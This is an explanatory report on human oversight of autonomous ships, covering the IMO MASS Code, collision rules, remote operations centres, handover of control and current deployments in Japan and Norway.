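# Human Oversight of Autonomous Ships: Remote Operators, Handover and Understanding What the Ship Will Do

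## What is an autonomous ship, and who controls it?

An autonomous ship can operate to some degree without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for international shipping, calls such a vessel a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The definition covers both a container ship that steers itself along a coast while two officers watch from the bridge and a survey vessel with nobody aboard whose pilot works in an office in another country.

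IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* uses "autonomous" to mean that equipment can determine what to do, under specified conditions, without human intervention. The Code is a non-mandatory set of standards for cargo ships that took effect on 1 July 2026. Ships have carried autopilots for about a century, but an autopilot is automated rather than autonomous by this definition, because it holds whatever heading a person sets.

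IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited. On the best-known autonomous cargo ships, people remain on the bridge and can take the controls. Who controls an autonomous ship depends on the task and the stage of the voyage.

### How people navigate a conventional ship

On a conventional ship, the watchkeeper is the officer in charge of navigation at a given time. The oldest part of the job is keeping a lookout, which means watching and listening for other vessels, lights, buoys and fog signals. Radar extends the lookout into darkness and fog by using radio echoes to measure the distance and bearing of objects, though rain and waves clutter the picture and small wooden or plastic boats return a weak echo. An electronic chart shows the ship's position against the depths, the coastline and the planned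 route. The automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. Many fishing boats and yachts carry no AIS transmitter, and ships that do can broadcast wrong data. Officers use VHF, a short-range voice radio, to talk to other ships and to the shore stations that manage traffic.

From the radar track of another ship the watchkeeper gets two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is how near the two ships will come if neither changes course or speed. The time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is how long remains until then. If **r** is the other ship's position relative to one's own, and **v** its relative velocity, then:

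TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|

Suppose a ship heads north at 12 knots. Another ship, 4 nautical miles to the east and 4.5 to the north, heads west at 9 knots. Relative to the first ship, the second moves west at 9 knots and south at 12. The ships will be closest in 24 minutes (the TCPA), when they will be half a nautical mile, or about 900 metres, apart (the CPA). Both figures hold only if neither ship turns, which is a strong assumption when two officers are each deciding whether to turn.

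The 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, the COLREGs, determine which ship should give way. Two power-driven vessels in sight of each other can meet in three basic ways. When they meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. When their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must give way. The other ship "stands on", meaning that it keeps its course and speed as long as the first ship is giving way as it should. When one ship comes up on another from behind, the overtaking ship keeps clear. In fog, when the ships cannot see each other, a separate rule applies and neither may simply stand on.

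In the example above, the northbound ship has the other on its starboard bow, so it must give way. Its current course would also take it across the other ship's bow, which the rules require it to avoid if it can. It would usually make an early, obvious turn to starboard and pass behind the other ship.

### Dividing the work between software and people

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) surveyed 100 studies of autonomous ships and described the usual architecture as guidance, navigation and control. The system works out where the ship is and what surrounds it (navigation), decides where to go (guidance) and moves the ship there (control). The IMO's MASS Code divides the work slightly more finely, so that a "control action" can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision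 or implementing that decision.

In the crossing encounter, radar, cameras, laser rangefinders, AIS receivers and satellite positioning supply raw data, which software merges into one list of nearby objects. In the analysis step, software classifies each object, projects its track and computes CPA and TCPA. The collision avoidance system, the part of the navigation system that plans manoeuvres around other vessels, then selects the turn to starboard. Control software converts the turn into rudder and engine orders.

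Autonomous navigation systems do not fully match a human watch, and they are weakest at handling sound. The COLREGs rely partly on sound signals, and officers settle many matters by radio. Most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate audible sounds or VHF calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), so somebody else has to cover that part of the lookout.

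That person may be a crew member or a remote operator, a qualified person who operates or supervises some of the ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC). The IMO calls whoever or whatever performs a control action an "agent", which can be a human or software. The Code divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. Any of these can be autonomous or remotely operated while the crew handles the rest. For example, software might track traffic and propose a turn that the officer on the bridge accepts or rejects, or it might avoid collisions by itself while a person ashore changes the route.

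Older schemes assign the whole ship a single level of autonomy. Zhang and colleagues trace the idea to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 set out ten levels running from manual work to full computer control. In 2018, the IMO defined four degrees for ships: automated processes with decision support, remote control with seafarers aboard, remote control with none aboard, and full autonomy. A single degree is convenient shorthand but describes a real voyage poorly, because the degree can change more than once along the way. For example, a ship might leave the berth under its officers' control, cross a bay by itself and then accept a new route from shore. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a fully autonomous ship keeps human monitoring and support, usually from shore.

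The MASS Code uses modes of operation instead. A mode describes whether the ship's functions run autonomously or are remotely operated, and whether there are people on board. For each mode, the designer has to write down which functions are autonomous or remote, which agent performs each one, who supervises it, and where that agent is located. The mode may change between phases of a voyage, according to criteria the designer also sets in advance.

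A shore operator's role depends on whether the ship is under remote control or remote supervision. In remote control, the operator handles the vessel in real time, while in remote supervision the system handles it and the operator steps in only when needed. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of supervising operator. A backup operator keeps evaluating the navigational information and judges whether to take over, but a passive operator stands by until the system signals that help is needed. The passive operator would therefore know much less about the ship's situation when a problem arises.

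### A voyage with a failed radar

On an imaginary voyage, a coastal container ship has two radars and a set of cameras but nobody aboard. An operator ashore takes it out of harbour by remote control. After the last buoy, the ship changes mode, and the navigation system steers while the operator supervises.

The ship may sail this way only inside its operational envelope, the documented capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole. The envelope includes the permitted area, the traffic, the weather, the data connection to shore, and the division of tasks between people and systems in each mode. The designers of this ship have decided that it needs either two working radars, or one radar plus cameras in clear weather. Each system also has its own narrower limits, which IMO calls its operational design domain.

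Two hours out, one radar fails. The detection system no longer has a spare radar and no longer meets its own limits. But the weather is clear, and the cameras and remaining radar still meet the requirements of the ship's envelope. The ship is now in a degraded state, which means that something has deviated from normal but the ship as a whole can carry on within its limits. The control room receives an alert.

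Then fog comes down and the cameras are useless. The ship can no longer stay inside its envelope, so it enters a fallback state that the designers chose and tested in advance for such a case. Here the fallback is to leave the traffic lane, slow down and hold position while sounding fog signals. The system notifies the operator. When the fog lifts or the radar works again, the ship follows a predefined procedure back to normal operation.

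A fallback state is harder to design for a ship than for a car, which can usually pull over. A stopped ship still drifts with wind and current, and other traffic has to avoid it. Holding position may be sensible in open water but dangerous in a narrow channel. IMO therefore allows a ship to have several fallback states and, where the risk assessment calls for it, expects more than one to be available at any time. If the ship cannot maintain any of them, for instance because the engine has also failed, contingency plans for anchoring, tug support or emergency assistance take effect. Under the Code, a faulty ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an "unsafe state".

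Control can change hands in two ways on such a voyage. The fog alert, with its request that the operator take charge, starts a handover, which depends on the system detecting its own trouble. A takeover starts when a person notices a problem and steps in without being prompted. For example, in clear weather earlier in the voyage, the operator might see a fishing boat on the camera feed that is missing from the system's list of objects, and override the navigation system. No alarm would sound in that case, so a takeover depends on the operator already paying attention.

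In both cases the operator needs situation awareness, which has three levels. The first is perception, such as noticing that one radar is dead, visibility is down to a few hundred metres, and there is an echo four miles off on the starboard bow. The second is comprehension, which means understanding that the echo is a ship on a crossing course, that the fog rule now governs the encounter, and that the remaining radar may be missing smaller boats. The third is projection, which means working out where both ships will be in ten minutes and whether slowing down will increase the distance between them or only delay the problem. An operator can have the first level in full, with every number on the screen correct, and still lack the other two.

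IMO's definition also covers the condition of the ship's own systems, so an operator who understands the traffic perfectly but doesn't know that the radar has failed does not meet it. Under the Code, the navigation system should also perceive, process and predict. An autonomous ship therefore has at least two pictures of its surroundings, one in software and one in a person's mind. Zhang and colleagues report that when the two differ, the operator's mental stress rises and decisions get worse.

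### What is sailing in late 2026

Japan has the largest group of autonomous ships on commercial cargo and passenger routes. They belong to MEGURI2040, a programme launched in February 2020 by the Nippon Foundation, a grant-making body. The programme aims for half of the country's coastal fleet to sail autonomously by 2040, mostly because of concerns about labour. The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) notes that a majority of domestic crew members are in their 50s, while about 400 inhabited islands depend on coastal shipping.

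Four ships now have government approval. The details below come from The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) and its later update (2026). Those on the Mikage's approval come from the Nippon.com article *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*.

| Ship | Type and size | Route | Commercial use of autonomous functions |
|---|---|---|---|
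| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger ferry, 942 gross tons, up to 500 passengers | Shin-Okayama to Shodoshima island | From 11 December 2025 |
| Genbu | New container ship, 5,689 gross tons | Kobe to Tokyo, with calls between | From 30 January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Roll-on/roll-off cargo ship, 11,413 gross tons | Kushiro to Hitachi | Announced 9 March 2026 |
| Mikage | Container ship, 749 gross tons | Kobe to Nagoya | After approval on 25 March 2026 |

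The foundation describes all four ships as "Level 4-equivalent", a term borrowed from the scale for self-driving cars, where Level 4 means automated operation without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) also reported "fully crewless operations" by the Hokuren Maru No. 2. The word "crewless" needs care, because a photograph in *Autonomous Seas* shows a crew member monitoring the navigation screens on the Genbu's bridge at night, and the caption credits the technology only with reducing the number of crew required. The foundation's announcements don't give crew numbers for any of the four ships or the share of each voyage that the system steers.

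Sources also differ on when the ferry entered service. The foundation counts the Olympia Dream Seto as in service from 11 December 2025, but The Nation's *World's 1st autonomous passenger ship to start service in Japan* (2025) described the voyages beginning that month as familiarisation and said full commercial operation would follow by the end of March at the earliest. Science Japan reported that the operator would make full use of the autonomous functions once crew members knew the system better. "Commercial service" in this programme is best read as meaning that a ship is on a paying route and has permission to navigate itself under set conditions, while the people aboard are still learning when to use that capability.

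Two shore centres support the four ships. One is at Nishinomiya in western Japan, and the other is in a trailer that can be moved away from a disaster. Their staff monitor the ships by satellite, watch the engines and plan routes. On 27 March 2026 the Nishinomiya centre gave the press a live demonstration of supporting the Genbu and the ferry at the same time. When the centre sends a new route, the ship changes course while under way, so a person ashore makes a navigational decision and software on board carries it out.

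Norway's best-known example is the Yara Birkeland, an electric container ship that carries fertiliser from Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles and about an hour away. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, says the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, under human supervision. People have stayed aboard since. Kongsberg, which supplies the ship's technology, reported that the crew fell from five at launch to three, with a plan to reduce it to two once the technician moved ashore.

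The move ashore is now well advanced, though more for machinery than for navigation. Massterly, a Norwegian operator of autonomous ships, supervises the Yara Birkeland from a ROC, along with the Marit and the Therese, two electric vessels of the grocery wholesaler ASKO. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025 and of two vessels per operator in October, followed by a three-vessel trial from February 2026. On the first three-ship shift, a single technician ashore coordinated with bridge teams aboard the vessels. Kongsberg explained that the work being transferred is the chief engineer's, which already consisted largely of monitoring control systems. Having one person monitor three engine rooms is a real change in how ships operate, but it is weak evidence that one person could keep a navigational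 watch over three ships, because the navigators were still aboard.

The Marit's design allows it to cross the Oslofjord with no one on board. But in July 2026, while awaiting final approval, it still sailed with two people who could take control, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

The Maritime Executive credits China's Zhi Fei, a container ship that entered service at Qingdao in 2022, with the first fully autonomous container voyage from end to end. This shows that the ship can make such a voyage, but not how it usually sails or with how many people.

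Most vessels with nobody aboard are small and do work other than carrying cargo. Reiner (2026), in *Autonomy Offshore*, called the crewless ocean-going cargo ship a longer-term challenge and said the current market is for small craft that survey seabeds and inspect pipelines, cables and wind farms. The 24-metre Reach Remote 1 is among the larger ones. Offshore Engineer's *Reach Remote 1 USV Cleared for Fully Remote Operations* reported in October 2025 that the Norwegian authorities had permitted it to work entirely by remote operation, without a support vessel nearby. By May 2026 Norway had certified it and the British regulator had found a legal way for it to inspect offshore installations in UK waters, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026). Krogness says it needs 75% fewer crew than the larger ships it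 replaces, and the remaining crew presumably work ashore.

Companies that run such vessels emphasize the role of people. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) described a centre for long-range survey vessels that opened in September, where certified master mariners pilot the vessels and keep a continuous watch. Haagensen's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (2026) described coastal surveillance in the Middle East, where operators at one onshore centre oversee several uncrewed vessels at once and intervene when required. Haagensen is an executive at Ocean Infinity, the company doing this work, so the account is the firm's own. Uncrewed vessels also carry freight on a very small scale. Jackson's *Maritime Robotics* reported that the Norwegian firm of that name had won the right to run its vessels with nobody aboard and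 had opened a freight route between its headquarters in Trondheim and its factory in Vanvikan.

Much of the remaining news concerns trials. The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping* covered a June 2026 demonstration in which an inland container vessel travelled through the port of Rotterdam. In August, CNA's *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations* (2026) announced tests in Singapore's port waters. Plans for the largest ships are even more modest. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reported an agreement to study an ore carrier whose bridge would be unmanned only in low-risk conditions, such as open ocean.

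## Which rules and habits assume a person on the bridge?

IMO acknowledges in the preamble to the MASS Code that it developed its existing rules for ships with at least a minimum crew on board. The two sets of rules that matter most for human oversight are the COLREGs, which cover lookout and collision avoidance, and the 1978 STCW Convention, which sets standards of training, certification and watchkeeping for seafarers. Both bind the states that have joined them, and the MASS Code supplements both.

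### Sight, hearing and the practice of seamen

Many of the COLREGs describe only how a ship must move. Rule 8, for instance, calls for early and substantial avoiding action, and software complies by making the correct turn. Rules 5 and 2 are harder for a machine to follow because they concern perception and judgement.

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" that suit the conditions, in order to fully assess the situation and the risk of collision. Radar and AIS count as "available means". The rule lists sight and hearing separately, and the governments that agreed it in 1972 presumably had human eyes and ears in mind.

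Rule 2 makes a vessel's owner, master and crew responsible for neglecting any precaution that "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the special circumstances may require. It also allows a ship to depart from the other rules when it must to avoid immediate danger. Suppose a motor yacht is crossing a ship's course and has to give way. If the ship's officer sees through binoculars that nobody is at the yacht's wheel, the officer will not count on the yacht giving way, and will sound the horn and get ready to turn. No rule mentions empty wheelhouses, but a court could still blame an officer who noticed one and did nothing.

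The STCW Convention also requires officers in charge of a navigational watch to spend their whole period of duty on the bridge or in a "directly associated location", such as the chartroom, according to *STCW Chapter VIII Watch keeping*. Under the US National Maritime Center's wording, an officer may be the sole lookout in daylight if the officer has first weighed the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and if help is immediately available to come to the bridge. The master must ensure that the whole arrangement is adequate, according to AMSA's *Watchkeeping standards*, an Australian reprint of the STCW principles. Habit matches these rules, and *B0*, a paper by Lehtovaara and Tervo for the technology company ABB, lists never leaving the bridge unattended among the key duties of the officer of the watch.

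The same STCW chapter gives engineers more freedom, letting the officer in charge of an engineering watch be on call if immediately available to attend the machinery spaces. This may help explain why Massterly could move the chief engineer's monitoring ashore while the navigators stayed on board.

The argument that cameras, microphones and a watchkeeper ashore can satisfy Rule 5 starts from the rule's purpose. If the aim is a full appraisal of the situation, it should not matter whether the watchkeeper looks through a window or a camera. Ships with fully enclosed bridges already use microphones to bring fog signals inside, and infrared cameras can pick out a boat at night that a person would miss. The rule also does not specify where the watchkeeper has to be.

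Opponents can point out that Rule 5 names sight and hearing before any equipment, which suggests that equipment adds to human senses and cannot replace them. They can also raise a practical objection. Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones argue in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience* that remote operators lose situation awareness because they rely solely on data, technology and connectivity. Rule 5 applies "at all times", but a watchkeeper ashore can no longer see or hear the ship's surroundings when the link fails.

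A qualified person with good cameras, live sound and a dependable link can reasonably claim to be keeping a proper lookout. The case for software alone is much weaker, because most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or radio calls. A ship that records a fog signal without recognising it has not kept a lookout by hearing. Rule 2 is more difficult still, because its standard is what competent seafarers ordinarily do, which nobody has written down as a specification.

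IMO has left both rules as they are. Under the MASS Code, an autonomous ship should comply with the COLREGs and has no privilege over conventional ships. In practice, the flag state (the government under whose flag the ship sails) will have to judge whether a particular set of sensors and people amounts to a proper lookout, and a court may judge it again after a collision.

### When a control room counts as the bridge

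Paragraph 14.1.3 of the MASS Code allows a flag state to consider a ROC a "directly associated location", a phrase from STCW, so that the watchkeeping rules can also apply to remote operators. Paragraph 14.1.2 allows it to consider the STCW standards for jobs there. If a flag state takes up both options, an operator hundreds of kilometres away is in the same legal position as an officer who has stepped into the chartroom.

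That is a considerable stretch, because the officer in the chartroom can return to the window in seconds. In May 2026, one delegation objected that the two paragraphs should not change mandatory requirements such as bridge watchkeeping, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The delegation also thought there was too little experience of ROCs to decide whether one could count as part of the bridge. The committee's working group reaffirmed both paragraphs, and each still contains the word "may".

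Two flag states can therefore reach opposite conclusions about identical control rooms. A non-mandatory code also cannot amend a treaty, so inspectors in a foreign port might not accept the flag state's interpretation of the treaty.

Once a flag state has accepted a ROC, the Code allows remote operators to keep a watch without being on board, and to share it with the crew if the lines of authority are clear. Companies should design watchkeeping duties "to maintain operational attentiveness", but the Code gives no method.

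### What the Code expects of the people in charge

The central provisions are in paragraph 8.7, on human oversight and control, in the part of the Code that applies to every autonomous ship. Like the rest of the Code, they use "should", so they are recommendations unless a state makes them binding.

Under paragraph 8.7.1, the crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, supervise it and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required.

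Paragraph 8.7.2 is more demanding. Its premise is that operating a ship without any human interaction has limitations, so the people in charge should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". Nobody could meet that standard literally, since taking over a ship in the middle of an encounter always carries some risk. The standard is also hard to reconcile with a passive operator, who stands by until the system requests help.

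Under paragraph 8.7.3, a human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and should have the means to intervene. Palbar Misas and colleagues, who quote an earlier draft of this principle, conclude that people will have to monitor or supervise even fully autonomous ships. The paragraph alone does not quite require that, since the master of a conventional ship remains responsible for it while asleep, when another officer has the watch. The need for a person's continuing attention comes from the duty to be always prepared, together with the provisions on watchkeeping.

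The master may be on board or in a ROC, and several masters may succeed one another on a voyage, but only one should be responsible for the ship at any moment. If there are "crew or persons on board", paragraph 14.2.1 places the master on board as well. This rules out the common cost-saving idea of sending two or three technicians with the ship while its master stays ashore. Read literally, the paragraph also means that a crewless ship needs a master on board once it picks up survivors. Yet IMO expects such a ship to give survivors a way of talking to the ROC, which implies that the master is still there.

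Under paragraph 8.7.4, the crew member or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situation awareness and assume responsibility before taking control. The Code doesn't specify how long this should be. It also gives no figure for a new master or a remote operator who takes over a watch, each of whom should get "sufficient time".

The override in paragraph 16.5 should work much faster. It should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and able to transfer control immediately. It applies to both remote and autonomous navigation, so an officer on the bridge could use it to take control back from the shore. But an operator can gain control of the rudder long before knowing which way to turn it.

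Paragraph 18.2.5 covers the transfer of control between stations. All the necessary information should transfer too, only one station should be able to control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and ashore should clearly show which station has control. The ship should stay under control throughout, and a transfer should still be possible when a control station fails.

Riviera's *Autonomous navigation technology gets double registry approval* reported that HD Hyundai, a South Korean shipbuilding group, passed control of a container ship between centres in Ulsan and Seongnam. This shows that the control link can be moved from one centre to another, but not whether the operators in the second centre understood the traffic when they took over.

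A flag state may agree to waive chapters in the part of the Code that includes the provisions on override and transfer, depending on what the ship does, but it cannot waive paragraph 8.7.

### Live intentions or documents?

Anyone supervising a navigation system needs to know the machine's intent, which covers its next planned action, the objective behind it, and what would make the system change its plan. Under paragraph 10.4 of the Code, headed "Transparency and explainability", software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". The paragraph describes the result as an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, backed by auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A company could therefore comply with good manuals and a training course, without showing the operator on watch why the ship is turning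 now.

Under paragraph 10.7, on controllability, operators should get accurate, timely and unambiguous live information, and indicators of "task status" that let them verify the system's behaviour at any time. However, task status does not include what the ship will do next. A display reading "collision avoidance active", for example, would not show the planned manoeuvre.

| Paragraph | What the operator should have | Live or documentary | Does it cover machine intent? |
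|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7.1 Oversight | Outputs to interpret and decisions to verify | Live | By implication |
| 8.7.4 Time and information | Enough information to take control | Live | Not specified |
| 10.4 Explainability | An understanding of the technology and its methods | Mostly documentary | No live display specified |
| 10.7 Controllability | Timely information and task status | Live | Status only |
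| 16.4.1 Voyage planning | A route for the master to check and approve | Before the system uses the route | Yes, for the route |
| 16.4.2 Situational awareness | Access to the system's information and analysis "as necessary" | Live | Possibly, through its projections |
| 16.4.3 Collision avoidance | Nothing specified for the operator | None | No |
| 16.4.4 Route monitoring | An alert when the ship needs to leave the plan | Live | Partly |
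| 16.5 Override | An immediate means of taking control | Live | No |
| 18.2.5 Transfer | Shared information and a clear sign of who has control | Live | No |

The Code is strictest about the voyage plan, which changes more slowly than the ship's other intentions. The navigation system should not use or modify a plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. The Code has no similar provision for the avoiding turn that the system works out ten minutes before a possible collision. The master should get an alert if circumstances force the ship off its plan, but the Code does not call for a display of the turn, the vessel that prompted it, or the conditions under which the system would change that decision.

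Paragraph 8.7.1 provides the best argument that the Code requires showing the operator what the ship intends to do in real time, because nobody can verify a decision without seeing it. However, the words "as appropriate" give a designer ample grounds to disagree. The Code is firmer on data logs, which should be detailed enough to reconstruct automated decisions. An investigator may therefore learn more afterwards about how the ship made a decision than the operator could see at the time.

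### Does compulsory oversight contradict autonomy?

Shani Friedman, a scholar of international law, thinks these provisions undermine the Code's own concept. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, Friedman (2026) argues that the Code defines autonomous operation by the absence of human intervention but then requires human oversight, human-centred design and minimum manning. She finds that paragraph 8.7.2 acknowledges this tension but does not resolve it, and she doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She also finds it unclear whether remote operation must involve a person. If it must, she suggests, the ship might not count as autonomous.

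The best reply is that "autonomous" describes what equipment can do by itself under specified conditions, while the oversight provisions describe what people should be able to do. When software chooses a turn and carries it out, it has acted without human intervention, even if an operator was watching and could have stopped it. Lehtovaara and Tervo make a related distinction between what a vessel can technically do and how people are using it at a given time, and they point out that an autonomous vessel need not be unmanned.

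The adopted wording also addresses some of the narrower points that Friedman based on a draft. A remote operator is "a qualified person", so the operator must be human. Remote operators can count toward the minimum manning, so that requirement alone does not ensure that anyone is on board.

So there is no logical contradiction, but a practical problem remains. A function is no longer autonomous if an operator has to confirm every decision before the ship acts. It is still autonomous if the operator only has to be always ready to take over, but then somebody has to monitor it, which reduces the saving in labour. Friedman sees a legal advantage in keeping people involved. The law of the sea treats marine pollution as something humans cause, so pollution from a ship with no human intervention might fall outside the definition.

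### What seafarers' bodies and states asked for

The chapter on manning and training began as a broader one on the "human element". In March 2025, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom jointly proposed a rewrite with the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute, a professional body. Their draft is Germany's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). According to IACS (2026), the association of the societies that inspect and certify ships, an IMO working group finalised the chapter that October. It became chapter 14 of the adopted Code.

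The adopted text includes most of what the sponsors asked for. It includes their proposals for a master on board whenever people are, one responsible master at a time, and manning levels that allow for fatigue and rest. It also includes their proposals that remote operators hold qualifications no lower than STCW standards, complete extra training in remote operation, and not be given any task they cannot carry out safely from shore.

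An earlier draft would have given the crew overriding authority over remote operators where safety was at stake. As a compromise, the sponsors replaced this with "clear lines of authority and responsibility", arguing that location alone should not decide who is in charge. IMO adopted their wording. The change takes less authority from seafarers than it might seem, because the master has to be on board with them anyway.

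The sponsors also wanted manning decisions to take account of weak or failing data links, and remote operators to be protected from too many systems and screens. Chapter 14 includes neither provision, although other chapters deal with connectivity and human-centred design in general terms. The sponsors proposed deleting a paragraph that let remote work count as sea service when officers renew their certificates, because they thought the STCW Convention already covered the matter. IMO kept the provision as an option for flag states.

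The draft also raised the question of whether one master could be responsible for several ships. An IMO joint working group had supported the idea in principle, but nobody had worked out the conditions, and the sponsors asked to postpone the question until after the Code's adoption. The adopted text limits each ship to one master at a time, but neither permits nor forbids one master being responsible for several ships.

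Some delegations were still dissatisfied in May 2026. The Cook Islands said that the Code gave too little consideration to the human element, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers who lose their jobs, particularly those from developing countries. Saudi Arabia had proposed adding provisions on human-automation interaction, but the committee postponed them. On training, IMO has adopted the general provisions, plans to issue guidance over the next few years, and will leave mandatory standards until later. For now, companies are hiring remote operators without a detailed international standard for the extra training these operators need.

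### A test case: the empty bridge

The conditional unmanned bridge shows how these provisions might work on a large ship. In June 2026 the owner Polaris Shipping, the shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the navigation company Avikus agreed to study it with ABS, an American classification society. On their test ship, a 325,000-tonne ore carrier, the bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions. According to ABS (2026), Avikus expects the conditional unmanned bridge to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code.

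Because the ship has a crew, its master must be on board, and the Code's provisions on alerts give the master access to them at all times. Somebody must also always be able and prepared to take over, but it is unclear where that person may be. An officer in a cabin is neither on the bridge nor, on any ordinary reading, in a directly associated location. The Code's paragraph on treating another place as part of the bridge applies only to ROCs, which by definition are remote from the ship. The Code therefore provides more clearly for a watchkeeper in an ROC than for one who is on board but away from the bridge.

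The partners have two obvious ways around this. A ROC could keep the watch while the bridge is empty, with the officers on board as a reserve. Or the flag state could accept an on-call officer as equivalent to one on the bridge.

The second option has a partial precedent. Some ships may sail with one person on the bridge in normal conditions, and Polish Register of Shipping's *One Man Bridge Operated (OMBO) Ships* (2022) defines a back-up officer whom the master designates to be on call to help on the bridge. This supports naming a particular person in advance, but it is less helpful on timing, because the back-up officer joins a colleague who already knows the situation. The first person to reach an unmanned bridge would have to work out the whole situation alone.

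How fast that person must arrive is still unknown. Existing STCW rules require help to be "immediately available" even to an officer keeping the lookout alone in daylight, and a slower response would be hard to justify when the bridge is empty. Under the study agreement, Polaris will derive figures, including human response times, from real crew operations. The choice of data will matter a great deal, because response times from officers already on watch would be a poor guide to how quickly someone asleep or at dinner could respond.

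Suppose a ship is making 12 knots when its sensors first detect a drifting fishing boat 3 nautical miles ahead. It will reach the boat in 15 minutes. If the officer takes 4 minutes to get to the bridge and 5 to understand the situation, 6 minutes remain to turn a very large ship. If the sensors detected the boat only at 1.5 miles, the ship would reach it before the officer was ready. The partners therefore have to consider the acceptable response time together with the distance at which the system can reliably detect small craft.

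Classification rules from ABS (2024) already assign risk levels to remote-control functions according to the level of supervision and the consequences of failure. The unmanned bridge is still only a concept study, and its planned result is a technical publication. The study has not yet produced evidence that an on-call officer can respond fast enough.

### When the Code could become mandatory

IMO aims to adopt the mandatory Code in 2030. Under the revised road map annexed to its committee report, it plans for the Code to enter into force on 1 January 2032, through a new chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. The U.S. Coast Guard forecasts the same years. Press reports can make the binding version seem closer than it is. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*, for example, gives 2030 as the year the Code takes mandatory form.

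Even the 2032 date is uncertain, because under the road map IMO will assess whether the mandatory Code is mature enough and may then revise the date. In May 2026 several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036, and the working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious. The schedule has slipped before. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported a plan to adopt the voluntary Code in the second half of 2024 and bring the mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. The voluntary Code was adopted about a year and a half late, and the mandatory one is now due four years later than planned.

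In the meantime, IMO intends to collect evidence from ships that use the voluntary Code, in what it calls an experience-building phase. The working group ran out of time to design this phase in May, so the committee passed the task to its December 2026 session. Delegates want to use this experience to answer, among other questions, whether a ROC can count as part of the bridge.

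## What changes when a watchkeeper supervises from a control room?

An officer who moves from the bridge to a ROC usually goes through two changes at once. They can no longer directly feel, hear or see what a person on board can, and they supervise a system that steers the ship instead of steering it themselves. *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams* (Lynch, 2025) distinguishes the effects of these changes: without physical cues, operators depend more on technology, and with more automation, their job becomes mainly monitoring.

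A watchkeeper can leave the ship without becoming a supervisor, or become one while still aboard. A pilot who drives a survey boat by joystick from an office is still steering. An officer on the bridge of the Genbu who watches the navigation system follow its route is supervising. Better cameras would help the pilot, but they would do little for a supervisor whose mind has wandered, on the ship or off it.

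### What an officer loses by leaving the ship

Officers on board learn a lot about their ship by feeling how it rolls and pitches, how the bow slams into a head sea, and how long the hull takes to respond to the rudder. Seafarers call this "ship sense". Man, Lundh and colleagues (2015), in *From desk to field*, describe it as a constant balancing of the ship's behaviour, its surroundings and the officer's own knowledge. Operators ashore have to get the same information through sensors and screens, and some of it doesn't reach them.

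Engineers lose as much as navigators when they move to a control room. Man and Persson (2026), in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries*, drew on 44 professionals, 27 of them navigators and 17 engineers or technical experts, mostly in Nordic ferry services and working ROCs. Engineers said they rely on odd noises and smells, such as burning insulation, to catch a fault before it reaches an alarm threshold. In a control room, they don't learn of the fault until the alarm sounds, so they start responding later and with less information.

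The operator's view is also worse in less obvious ways. Officers judge the risk of collision partly by whether the direction of another ship changes as it approaches. If the other ship stays in line with the same window frame while growing larger, the two ships will probably meet. A camera shows only part of the scene, and a panorama stitched from several cameras can distort angles near the joins. A flat screen also removes the depth perception that two eyes provide at short range, which matters in the last few metres before a quay. If sound comes through a single loudspeaker, the operator can hear a foghorn but can't tell which side it is on.

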